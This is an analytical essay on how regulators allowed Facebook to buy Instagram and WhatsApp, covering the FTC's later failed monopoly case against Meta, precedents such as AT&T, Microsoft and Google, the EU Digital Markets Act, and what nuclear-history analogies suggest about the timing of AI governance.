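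In 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to restrict unequal voting rights by telling stock exchanges not to list companies that took voting power away from their existing shareholders. A federal court struck down the rule in 1990 because Congress had not given the agency power over how companies govern themselves. Even under that rule, a new company could have listed with two classes of shares, as Google did in 2004. An exchange could have refused to list Facebook without a government rule, but New York's two big exchanges were competing for the listing.

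Stopping this would therefore have required an act of Congress, and there was little demand for one. Investors knew the terms and bought the shares anyway. Users had the most reason to object, but they had no part in the sale.

### The privacy settlement

The FTC's case began with complaints from EPIC and other groups in 2009 and 2010. In December 2009 Facebook had made public some information that users had chosen to keep private, such as their friend lists. It had also told users they could let only friends see what they posted, although outside apps their friends used could still collect it.

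Under the settlement, which the FTC announced in November 2011 and made final in August 2012, Facebook had to:

- stop misrepresenting how it protected users' information;
- get users' express consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed;
- cut off access to a user's material within 30 days after the user deleted an account;
- run a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

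Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally could not impose one for a first offence of this kind. The agency could seek penalties if the company broke the order.

The order did not limit what data Facebook could collect from its users, how it could use that data for advertising or which companies it could buy. It also let outside programs keep collecting data about users' friends, as long as Facebook described the practice truthfully and respected people's settings. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, dissented partly because he feared that the order did not clearly cover deceptive data sharing by these programs. A personality quiz later used this access to gather data on as many as 87 million people for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

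The FTC could have bargained harder, since Facebook wanted to settle before it listed its shares. But the agency's case was about deception, and a court would have had little reason to order a company to stop growing because it had misled its users. The FTC therefore could not easily threaten to win more at trial than it got in the settlement. Competition law gave it more direct power over growth, and it had the chance to use that power five months later.

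### Instagram

On 8 April 2012 Zuckerberg agreed with Kevin Systrom, Instagram's co-founder, to buy the photo-sharing app for $1 billion in cash and shares. Instagram was eighteen months old and had 13 employees and no revenue. It had 35 million users worldwide, but only about 3.9 million Americans used it each month, about 2.5% of Facebook's 159 million. Facebook's share price then fell, and by the time the FTC finished its review the deal was worth about $748 million, according to the Associated Press (2012).

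American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large mergers and wait before completing them. The FTC rarely demands more documents during the wait, but it did for Facebook's purchase of Instagram, and its review took over four months. Its lawyers and economists recommended closing the case, and the commissioners agreed, five to none. The FTC (2012) announced the result in a few lines and gave no reasons. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the agency keep the staff's memos secret, so outsiders still do not know which harms it considered.

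The British Office of Fair Trading (OFT) did explain why it cleared the deal in August 2012. Its decision, *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012), considered three ways the purchase might reduce competition. One was the loss of rivalry between photo apps, but the OFT thought Instagram had several strong competitors that mattered more than Facebook's own new app, Facebook Camera. Another was that Facebook might shut out rivals by blocking other photo apps from its network or stopping Instagram's users from posting elsewhere. The OFT thought Facebook had little to gain from this, because photos from other apps gave people a reason to visit Facebook.

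The remaining possibility was that Instagram would grow to compete with Facebook for advertisers. The office saw no strong reason to expect this from an app that had never sold an advertisement, and it did not think Instagram was better placed than other firms to compete. This was the most important of the three possibilities, but the office mostly treated Instagram as a camera with some social features and gave too little weight to how people used it. Facebook could sell advertising because people spent time there looking at their friends' posts, and Instagram's users were already doing much the same on their phones.

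### WhatsApp

WhatsApp was much larger, with 320 million registered users by April 2013 and 800,000 more joining each day. In February 2014 Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion for the messaging service, including $3 billion for its founders and staff.

The FTC had reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram thoroughly by its own standards, but it spent less than a month on the WhatsApp deal. It demanded no extra documents and relied on the companies' filings and interviews with other firms. The United States had the most direct power over Facebook and WhatsApp but the least at stake, because WhatsApp had reached only 9% of its smartphone users, compared with 94% in Mexico and 99% in Spain. The FTC did warn the two companies in a letter that WhatsApp must still keep its privacy promises to users.

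The European Commission did not automatically have the power to review Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, because that power depended on the companies' sales and WhatsApp's were too low. Facebook asked the Commission to take the case anyway, to avoid separate reviews in several countries. The Commission cleared the deal in October 2014 without a full investigation. It reasoned that people often used several messaging apps at once and could switch easily, and that WhatsApp and Facebook's own Messenger were not close competitors. It also concluded that even if Facebook used WhatsApp's data to target advertisements, other companies would still have plenty of data of their own.

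Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp users to their Facebook accounts. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could use them to match the accounts. The Commission found that matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information. It let the clearance stand because its original review had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match accounts and had found no serious harm to competition.

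The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price. A company that expected no other penalty would still have had good reason to give whichever answer got the deal approved.

### What Facebook's managers wrote

Congress and the FTC later published many of Facebook's internal emails. In one from February 2012, Zuckerberg told his chief financial officer that he wanted to buy Instagram and similar companies partly to "neutralize a potential competitor" and partly to improve Facebook's own service. He explained that each way of sharing things online had network effects, so the first company to succeed with one was hard to displace. He wrote that "what we're really buying is time", because Facebook planned to copy Instagram's ideas within a year or two, and buying the company would keep anyone else from reaching the same size first.

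He soon wrote again that he had not meant to suggest buying companies "to prevent them from competing in any way", and that he was mostly excited about what they could build together. He may have expressed himself badly the first time, or realised how the email would look. After the deal he told employees that buying Instagram was "a no brainer" because it had been "on the path to win", which fits the first email better.

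The fear behind the WhatsApp deal was less direct. Several Asian messaging apps had become social networks, and in February 2013 Zuckerberg told his board that a messaging app that did this was the greatest competitive danger to Facebook. Another executive wrote that the possibility kept him awake at night. Yet in his notes from a meeting with WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum, Zuckerberg wrote that Koum looked down on the Asian apps' extra features and wanted to stick to messages.

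Facebook and the FTC dispute how much of this regulators saw at the time. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Bought Instagram To Neutralize A Competitor, Emails Show* reports that Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 he thought the FTC "had all these documents" in 2012. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Withheld Information on Instagram, WhatsApp Deals, FTC Says* (2024) reports that the FTC told a court four years later that the company had held back important documents, and that the agency had carried out only a limited review, at the company's request. The FTC either misjudged the evidence, if Zuckerberg was right, or agreed to look at less than it could have demanded, if its own account is correct.

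The emails are also a selected sample, since the people who published them were building a case against Facebook. James Boasberg, the judge in the FTC's lawsuit, warned that companies protective of their dominance can overstate threats. Facebook also worried about Path, a social network that never caught on. But the emails show that Zuckerberg understood in 2012 how Instagram could take his users, while regulators were comparing Instagram with other camera apps.

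### Later studies of the decisions

In *Merger Policy in Digital Markets* (2021), Elena Argentesi and colleagues reviewed how the British authorities had handled Facebook's purchase of Instagram. They first listed almost 300 companies that Amazon, Facebook and Google had bought between 2008 and 2018. Nearly 60% were four years old or younger, when sales and market shares are of little use in judging a company's prospects. They then compared the harms the Office of Fair Trading had considered with those it could have considered using what was known in 2012, and with how the market developed.

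They found gaps in the analysis of whether Instagram could have become a competitor, but did not find that the office should have blocked the deal. The method can show whether officials asked good questions, but not how Instagram would have done alone, because its success after 2012 was partly Facebook's work.

Other economists have looked for "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival to shut down its product. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 purchases by the five largest American technology companies between 2015 and 2017. The buyers usually discontinued the product under its original name, but only one case looked like a possible killer acquisition. In most of the others, the buyers probably wanted the staff or technology.

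That is reassuring about the typical purchase, but it doesn't help assess the two that mattered most, because Facebook kept both apps running and invested in them. After Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, Zuckerberg wanted to cut back or cancel the company's own app, Facebook Camera, which it later discontinued.

### Could a court have stopped the purchases?

To block Facebook's purchase of Instagram over the companies' objections, the FTC would have had to persuade a judge. The main American merger law, the Clayton Act, forbids purchases whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the agency would not have needed to prove that Instagram was certain to succeed.

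The FTC could also have relied on a 2001 appeals court decision against Microsoft, which held that a monopolist may not crush "nascent, albeit unproven, competitors", even if nobody can know how they would have turned out. Boasberg reasoned in 2024 that buying such a competitor is no better than crushing it, and that the law should presume such a purchase by a monopolist to be harmful. He thought the evidence on Instagram was strong enough for a trial. Every precedent he needed already existed in 2012, when Facebook bought Instagram. The FTC's case would have been easier then in one respect, because Facebook could not have pointed to ten years of improvements to Instagram. It could only have predicted them, and judges are sceptical of companies' predictions about the benefits of their mergers.

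But the FTC would have had to make an unusual argument about a free service with no revenue and 2.5% as many American users as Facebook. Courts usually measure harm to competition by prices and market shares. Courts that accepted arguments about potential competitors mostly required at least a "reasonable probability" that the company would have entered the market. No appeals court had yet applied the Microsoft decision to the purchase of a start-up. The FTC would also have had to prove that Facebook was a monopolist, only three years after it overtook Myspace and one year after Google launched a rival network. Even in 2024, Boasberg thought the FTC's positions sometimes strained the precedents "to their limits".

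If the FTC had Facebook's internal emails, it would probably have had a little less than an even chance of winning a case against the Instagram deal. Its case against the WhatsApp deal was much weaker. Both WhatsApp founders testified that they had no plans for a social network, and ITIF (2024), a think tank critical of the FTC's later lawsuit, called the evidence that WhatsApp could have become a rival "threadbare at best". A government lawsuit can also end a deal without a verdict, because companies often abandon the deal rather than wait a year for the court to rule.

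### Would Instagram have become a rival?

Facebook argues that Instagram might not have survived on its own. The app ran on rented servers and suffered repeated outages and attacks by spammers. Its founders felt they had to watch it day and night or it would come "crumbling down". Instagram also had no plan to make money. Facebook gave it data centres, engineers, spam protection and a system for selling advertisements, and most promising start-ups fail without such help.

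These are the problems of a company growing faster than it can hire, and investors had just valued Instagram at $500 million. Instagram had grown from 25,000 users on its first day to 35 million, while Path had reached only about 2 million. Instagram's founders were considering adding video and private messages, which would have made it more like Facebook, and both later testified that they saw the two companies as competing or about to compete. Instagram would also have had money if the authorities had stopped the deal, because Facebook had promised to pay it $200 million in that case, more than three times what investors had put into it.

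Facebook would have fought back. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reports that when Systrom was weighing the offer, Matt Cohler, an Instagram investor and former Facebook executive, expected Facebook to go into "destroy mode" whether or not Systrom sold. Snapchat's history gives some idea of how this might have gone. Its founders reportedly turned down about $3 billion from Facebook in 2013, and the company sold advertisements and stayed independent. In 2016 Instagram copied Snapchat's most popular feature, posts that disappear after a day, and within a year more people used the copy every day than used Snapchat.

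An independent Instagram would therefore probably have survived, and it had better prospects than Snapchat because it was already ahead of Facebook in sharing photos on phones. It might still have ended up much smaller than it became under Facebook, but Facebook's other competitors would have been better off because Facebook would have had to copy Snapchat without using Instagram.

### Who would have held control instead?

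Blocking a purchase does not guarantee that a start-up stays independent. Google had been trying to buy WhatsApp since at least 2010, and in one presentation it suggested turning the app into a mobile social network. If the FTC had stopped Facebook from buying WhatsApp, Google might have bought it instead. That would have weakened Facebook, but Google already had most of the world's searches, the largest video site and the operating system on most smartphones. To keep WhatsApp independent, regulators would have had to block that sale too.

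Network effects would also have limited the number of winners. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Internal Memo on Rivals Undercuts Antitrust Defense* describes an internal memo by Thomas Cunningham, then a data scientist at Facebook, who argued that only one messaging app and one sharing app could dominate a market. If he was right and governments had blocked the deals, an independent Instagram might have replaced Facebook instead of sharing the market with it, and Systrom would then have had much the same power over users that Zuckerberg had.

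Separate ownership would still have made a difference. Messaging and sharing are different services, so even on Cunningham's theory they could have had different owners. Zuckerberg controlled most of Facebook's votes, so buying Instagram and WhatsApp gave him the final say over three of the world's largest communication services. WhatsApp's founders disliked advertising and had charged some users $0.99 a year, so people who objected to Facebook's use of their data would have had a large alternative with a different business model. Neither service would have given its users a vote, but users could more easily have left one owner for another.

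The European Commission could also have taken a smaller step in 2014 by clearing the merger on the binding condition that Facebook keep WhatsApp's data apart from its own. Facebook could hardly have called this a burden while it was telling the Commission that it could not reliably match accounts across the two services. The company would still have owned both, but it would have needed the Commission's permission to link them in 2016.

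## Can concentrated control be undone later?

In December 2020 the FTC asked a federal court in Washington to make Facebook give up Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency had allowed it to buy in 2012 and 2014. The FTC argued that Facebook had kept an illegal monopoly by buying them. If the FTC had won, the missed chance to block the purchases would have reduced competition for some years, but not permanently.

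Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint in 2021 because the agency had barely tried to show that Facebook had a monopoly. He let a fuller version go ahead in 2022, held a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025, and ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* calls the ruling the government's first loss on the merits in its monopoly cases against big technology platforms.

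### Which market was Meta in?

Under American law, a monopoly is illegal only if the firm gained or kept it by means other than competing well. The FTC also had to define the market it accused Meta of monopolizing. It chose "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a little-used app called MeWe. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

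Courts usually settle such disputes by imagining that one firm owns all the products in the proposed market. If that firm could profitably raise its prices by about 5%, the market is wide enough. If the increase would drive too many customers to other products, those products belong in the market too. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether a single owner could profitably make the apps about 5% worse, for instance by adding advertisements.

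Nobody could run that test directly, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) relied on what people did when an app became costlier to use or disappeared. John List, an economist working for Meta, tracked the phone use of 6,000 people, then paid some of them, chosen at random, $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their time on those apps by about two-thirds. Among people cutting back on Instagram, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its earlier share of phone use. The figure was 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat.

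India's 2020 ban on TikTok was a longer test. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. List compared India with a group of countries whose combined use had followed India's before the ban. In that group, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by about 25%.

Meta's apps had also changed. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of their time on the apps watching videos, many of them posted by strangers and picked by an algorithm, much as on TikTok.

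If the market included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent on these apps. With TikTok but not YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%. Courts generally want at least 65% before they infer a monopoly, so the FTC lost under either definition of the market.

### The cellophane problem

In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*, six economists (Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues, 2026) told the appeals court that Boasberg had repeated a famous mistake from a 1956 case about du Pont, which made cellophane. The Supreme Court found that buyers would switch to other wrappings if cellophane's price rose, and concluded that du Pont had no monopoly. But cellophane already cost two to seven times as much as the alternatives. Any monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so their willingness to leave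 at that price does not show that the monopolist lacks power.

Meta, likewise, might already show as many ads in its apps as users will tolerate. The economists add that a product can belong to more than one market. Light beer, for example, competes both with other light beers and with beer in general. Meta could therefore face real competition for short videos but very little for friends' posts.

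Boasberg had considered the cellophane problem. He wrote that it could not explain why people rushed to Instagram when TikTok vanished, and that advertisements seemed to matter too little, since users who saw none spent only 7% more time on Facebook. The economists instead took that figure to mean that a company that gains so little use by removing advertisements has no reason to remove them, whether or not it is a monopolist.

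I find Boasberg's evidence strong that Facebook competes for people's spare time. It is weaker on whether people have an alternative to Facebook for seeing a cousin's photographs, which was much of what they used it for in 2012.

### A monopoly on the day of judgment

The most important part of the ruling for late action is that Boasberg required proof that Meta had monopoly power in 2025. The FTC sued under a law that lets it go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules it enforces, and he took the present tense literally. He therefore never decided whether the purchases had been illegal when Facebook made them, though he accepted that social networking apps may have been a separate market in 2020, and even in 2012 and 2014.

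Under this rule, an agency can win only if the monopoly lasts until the case ends. Suppose a market has a 10% chance each year of changing enough to end a monopoly. An agency that was right when it sued would then lose a five-year case about 41% of the time for that reason alone.

Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia object that companies would gain by dragging out their cases. In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026), they warn that a defendant could withhold recent data while its market share was rising and volunteer it while the share was falling. They want courts to decide whether a company broke the law based on the facts at the time the agency sued, and to use current facts only when choosing a remedy.

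In 2020, most of the states also sued Facebook over the same purchases, but Boasberg dismissed their case because they had waited too long, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Facebook cannot use that defence against the federal government, but the FTC can still lose because of the years that pass after it sues.

There is a sound argument for Boasberg's rule. Courts break up companies to change the future, and if the monopoly has already ended, a break-up may do more harm than good. He also said that the FTC's approach might be sensible but that Congress had not enacted it. Congress could therefore change the rule by amending a few words.

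The rule may not apply to every late challenge either. The Justice Department sues under other laws, and in 1957 it persuaded the Supreme Court that du Pont's stake in General Motors, bought some forty years earlier, was illegal. But *Musings on Meta*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the main merger law is also written in the present and future tenses, so other companies may use Meta's argument.

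The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Observers thought the ruling would be hard to overturn (Law360, *FTC Must Scale a Slick Wall to Revive Meta Suit*, 2026). The agency argues that it had to prove a monopoly only as of 2020 and that TikTok's later growth is "irrelevant" (MediaPost, *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*). Meta replied in August that this reading of the law is unprecedented (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). In October the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

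### Did TikTok make the lost chance harmless?

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) defends Meta and accuses the FTC of "regulator's remorse". On this view, Facebook bought its rivals, the government did nothing, and a new rival came anyway. TikTok entered the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Meta had to rebuild both its apps around short videos, which cost about $4 billion in 2024 alone. If a newcomer could force that change, the opportunity regulators missed in 2012 may have mattered less than critics believe.

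This is a serious argument against any claim that network effects had locked in Facebook's position for good. TikTok did not have to overcome those effects, because its algorithm could entertain people who knew nobody there. In Pierson's urn model, this amounts to people moving to another urn, where Facebook's existing lead did not count.

The escape was slow, though, with six years between the Instagram deal and TikTok's arrival, and Facebook faced less competition in that time than it might have. TikTok's position was also insecure. In January 2025 an American law aimed at its Chinese ownership took it offline for about half a day, and Americans spent at least 58% more time on Instagram while it was down.

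Competition law also measures market power, which is narrower than concentrated control. Meta is not a monopolist if it has 30% of people's time, but Zuckerberg still controls the company. Users can watch videos on TikTok instead, but that gives them no say in how he runs Meta.

### The telephone monopoly

Late action has worked before, most clearly against AT&T. The company had dominated the American telephone industry for decades when the Justice Department sued it in 1949. Its Bell System ran most local lines and nearly all long-distance ones, and bought its equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T but settled for less in January 1956. AT&T kept the subsidiary, agreed to stay out of most other industries, and had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other American companies without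 charge.

To measure the effect of the free patents, Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited the 7,820 Bell patents covered by the decree. They compared this with citations to other patents of the same age and technology that had attracted similar interest before the lawsuit. The comparison is fairer because the decree covered Bell's whole collection, not a selection of its most promising inventions.

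Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years after the decree. The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, and small and young firms accounted for much of it. Within the industry, Bell still bought its equipment from itself, so a rival that could now use its patents had hardly anyone to sell to, and the decree did not weaken Bell's hold on the telephone industry.

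The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In January 1982, a year into the trial, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and on 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional firms. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional firms had to connect customers to every long-distance carrier on equal terms, which removed AT&T's main way of holding back competitors. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to under 60% ten years later.

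In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer compared patenting in telecommunications with patenting in other fields before and after the break-up. Telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by about 19%, and companies unconnected with Bell drove the increase. This estimate is less secure than the one for 1956 because computers and optical fibre were transforming the industry at the same time. Still, it does not support the fear that breaking up the owner of Bell Labs would make the country less inventive.

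Technology also helped the break-up. Regulators allowed MCI to start in 1969, and microwave radio let it build a rival long-distance network without laying cable across the country. Local service stayed a monopoly in most places because a competitor would have had to run a new wire to every house. Several of the regional firms later merged, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

### Microsoft and Google

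The government came close to breaking up Microsoft as well. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the company to split into two firms, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later an appeals court upheld his main finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected the Windows monopoly, but cancelled the break-up. As the Texas Office of the Attorney General recounts, the court had narrowed the case against Microsoft, and Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy although the two sides disputed the facts. He had also discussed the case privately with journalists.

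The Bush administration gave up on breaking up Microsoft and settled the case in November 2001. Under the settlement, Microsoft had to let computer makers install competing programs and give rivals the technical information they needed to work with Windows. This came too late for Netscape, the browser company at the centre of the case, which had sold itself to AOL in 1999. It may have helped later companies. Some people credit the lawsuit with making Microsoft too cautious to crush Google, though nobody can say how much it contributed.

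The same appeals court acknowledged in 2001 that technology markets change while judges deliberate. It concluded that such changes should affect the remedy but not the finding of liability, because other companies need to know what the law forbids. The states now cite that passage against Boasberg's ruling.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make it the default. By the time he chose a remedy, in September 2025, AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, which he took as a reason for restraint. He refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban the payments altogether, but he barred exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they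 asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

Meta avoided any finding that it had broken the law because of new competition. Google was found to have broken the law, and avoided only the harshest remedy for the same reason. Other companies now have a precedent against Google's contracts but none on Facebook's purchases.

In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies in the technology that websites use to sell advertising. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange. After a two-week trial on remedies that autumn, she said she was concerned about how long a sale would take, since Google was sure to appeal first. Rules on Google's conduct could take effect sooner.

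### Europe's attempt to skip the trial

The European Union passed a law meant to avoid these delays. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) has imposed a fixed list of duties on "gatekeepers", a group that includes Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The European Commission selects gatekeepers mainly by size, using criteria such as at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission does not have to prove that they are monopolists or argue over whether TikTok is a substitute for Instagram.

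Some of the DMA's duties resemble measures that earlier regulators could have imposed but didn't. Meta needs users' consent to combine their data across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, much like the condition that the Commission could have attached to the WhatsApp deal in 2014. WhatsApp must also connect with rival messaging services that ask. Katz and Shapiro found that large networks tend to resist this kind of compatibility. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about every digital company they buy, however small, although the DMA does not itself let the Commission block the purchase.

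The Commission imposed its first fines in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription. In December 2025 Meta agreed to offer Europeans a free version that used less of their data.

The measured effects are mixed, and most come from the first two years:

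- **Subscriptions.** Meta's version without advertisements cost from €5.99 a month, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard that fewer than 0.01% of users had bought it. People may still dislike being tracked, since the alternative was free.
- **Browsers.** Apple had to show iPhone users a list of browsers to choose from. Mozilla said that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, but from a very small base.
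- **Maps.** Google removed direct links to Google Maps from its European search results. Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi (2024), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, found that more people then searched for Google Maps by name, with no clear gain for its rivals.
- **Messaging.** In November 2025 WhatsApp began connecting with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, better-known rivals, had declined because they thought that connecting would weaken their users' privacy.

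The DMA has so far changed what large companies must offer more than what people use. Two years is a short time to judge it, and AT&T's competitors needed about a decade to take a large share of long-distance calls. But the maps result suggests that habit can keep a service in the lead after the rule that favoured it has gone.

### What late action needed

How far each attempt got depended on whether the legal power to act already existed, whether a court or regulator would still accept the proof of harm as current, and whether someone could still carry out the remedy.

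| Attempt | Legal power | Proof of current harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1956 | Competition law of 1890 | Never tested, because AT&T settled | Free patent licences, easy to carry out |
| AT&T, 1984 | The same | Strong enough for AT&T to settle during the trial | Separation along existing company lines |
| Microsoft, 2000–2001 | The same | Upheld on appeal | Break-up cancelled, rules on conduct kept |
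| Google search, 2024–2025 | The same | Accepted, though AI chatbots softened the remedy | Data sharing and limits on contracts |
| Meta, 2020–2025 | FTC law that covers present and imminent violations | Rejected, because of TikTok and YouTube | Never reached |
| Digital Markets Act, from 2024 | New law of 2022 | Not required | Fixed duties, with fines |

The legal power to undo concentrated control is the one requirement that an earlier generation can supply. American prosecutors could sue AT&T, Microsoft and Google because Congress had passed a broad law against monopolies in 1890, before anyone had built a computer. The IAEA's inspectors likewise benefited from a clause that diplomats had thought naive in 1956. Europe had to write a new law, and by the time its duties took effect, Facebook had owned WhatsApp for more than nine years.

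Evidence of harm goes out of date faster in a market that changes quickly. AT&T's local wires were much the same in 1984 as when the government sued ten years earlier, whereas Boasberg remarked that Meta's apps had changed every time he looked at them. A regulator who waits for better evidence may end up with evidence about a product that no longer exists.

Remedies also become less practical over time, and break-ups do so fastest. AT&T's local companies already had their own staff, territories and accounts, so lawyers could separate them along existing lines. Facebook, by contrast, spent years merging its services. Before the FTC sued, Scott Hemphill, a law professor who later became its expert witness, urged it to seek a quick court order stopping Facebook from combining its messaging systems, because a later separation would be harder. The FTC never obtained one. Courts can still order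 licences, access rules and limits on data long after a break-up has become impractical, because these remedies leave the company whole. But the 1956 decree suggests that they may also leave the monopoly in place.

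## Do these cases tell us when to govern AI?

Politicians use these histories to argue about when to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and should act on AI before its threats became real. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, pointed to successes when he told the Security Council in November 2026 that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

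The same event can support different policies. Eisenhower's 1953 speech was the model for "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal under which countries would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits widely and keep essential inputs such as computer chips from states that refused to join. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) used the speech to argue for federal rules that would secure American leadership.

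### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for policies to carry over. Hatz accepts most of the differences, but also finds three uses of the comparison in these works that do not depend on close similarity.

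Some writers on AI borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power could sabotage the other's AI facilities, which might deter both from trying to dominate through AI.

Toby Ord drew a caution for AI from the Manhattan Project. He studied how Soviet spies got into it and concluded that a leading AI project would leak too, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a project that put off safety research until the last moment would have little time for it.

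Researchers also use history to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. In 1946 the American government seriously proposed international control of the world's uranium, so a researcher who suggests something as drastic for AI can at least show that it is not unthinkable.

This last use is the easiest to defend but the least informative, because a proposal can be thinkable and still hopeless. It may also take time from more practical work, such as technical standards. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this argument about an "IAEA for AI" in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Hatz's sample probably leans towards people who like the comparison, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations.

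Other technologies offer other models. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, matches them to different kinds of AI:

- AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor may suit a broad international structure like the nuclear one;
- AI that poses little risk may suit the internet's model;
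- AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain may suit the model used for genetic engineering, though Vermeer advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

This is a sensible way to choose, but one AI model can belong in two of these categories at different times. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre. Once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, so controls borrowed from the nuclear case would have to work before publication. The internet was also governed less loosely than it sounds, since the US government kept final authority over the root of the domain name system until 2016.

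### Should governments act early or wait?

The case for acting early is that few actors lead today and few rules are settled. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that international rules for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

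Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chip making will stay limited to a few companies, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make the chips themselves. They offer this as an objection to nuclear-style control, but it is also a reason to act soon, since a rule that works through a few chip makers gets weaker as their number grows.

People also began warning about concentrated control much earlier with AI than they did with Facebook. In 2025 Yejin Choi of Stanford University told the Security Council that progress in AI was too concentrated among a handful of companies and countries (Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025). A United Nations record of a Council meeting that year includes a warning that AI might enable a "disproportionate economic, political or military concentration of power". In November 2026 Guterres said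 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Regulators of AI cannot claim that they were unaware of the danger, although people still disagree about how a lead in AI would turn into lasting power.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. On this view, the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see that restraint would benefit them all.

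Shared interest explains treaties between rivals well, but it is less comforting as a guide to governing AI. More than two decades passed between the Baruch Plan and the NPT, and the shared interest that finally produced a treaty was in restraining everyone else. If the United States and China found a similar interest in AI, they might agree to keep other countries from getting the most powerful systems, which would concentrate control further.

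The patient argument also gives a government no reason to delay regulating companies on its own territory, because doing so doesn't require a rival's consent. The government's leaders may still hold back for fear of helping the rival's companies, so a race between states can leave companies unchecked.

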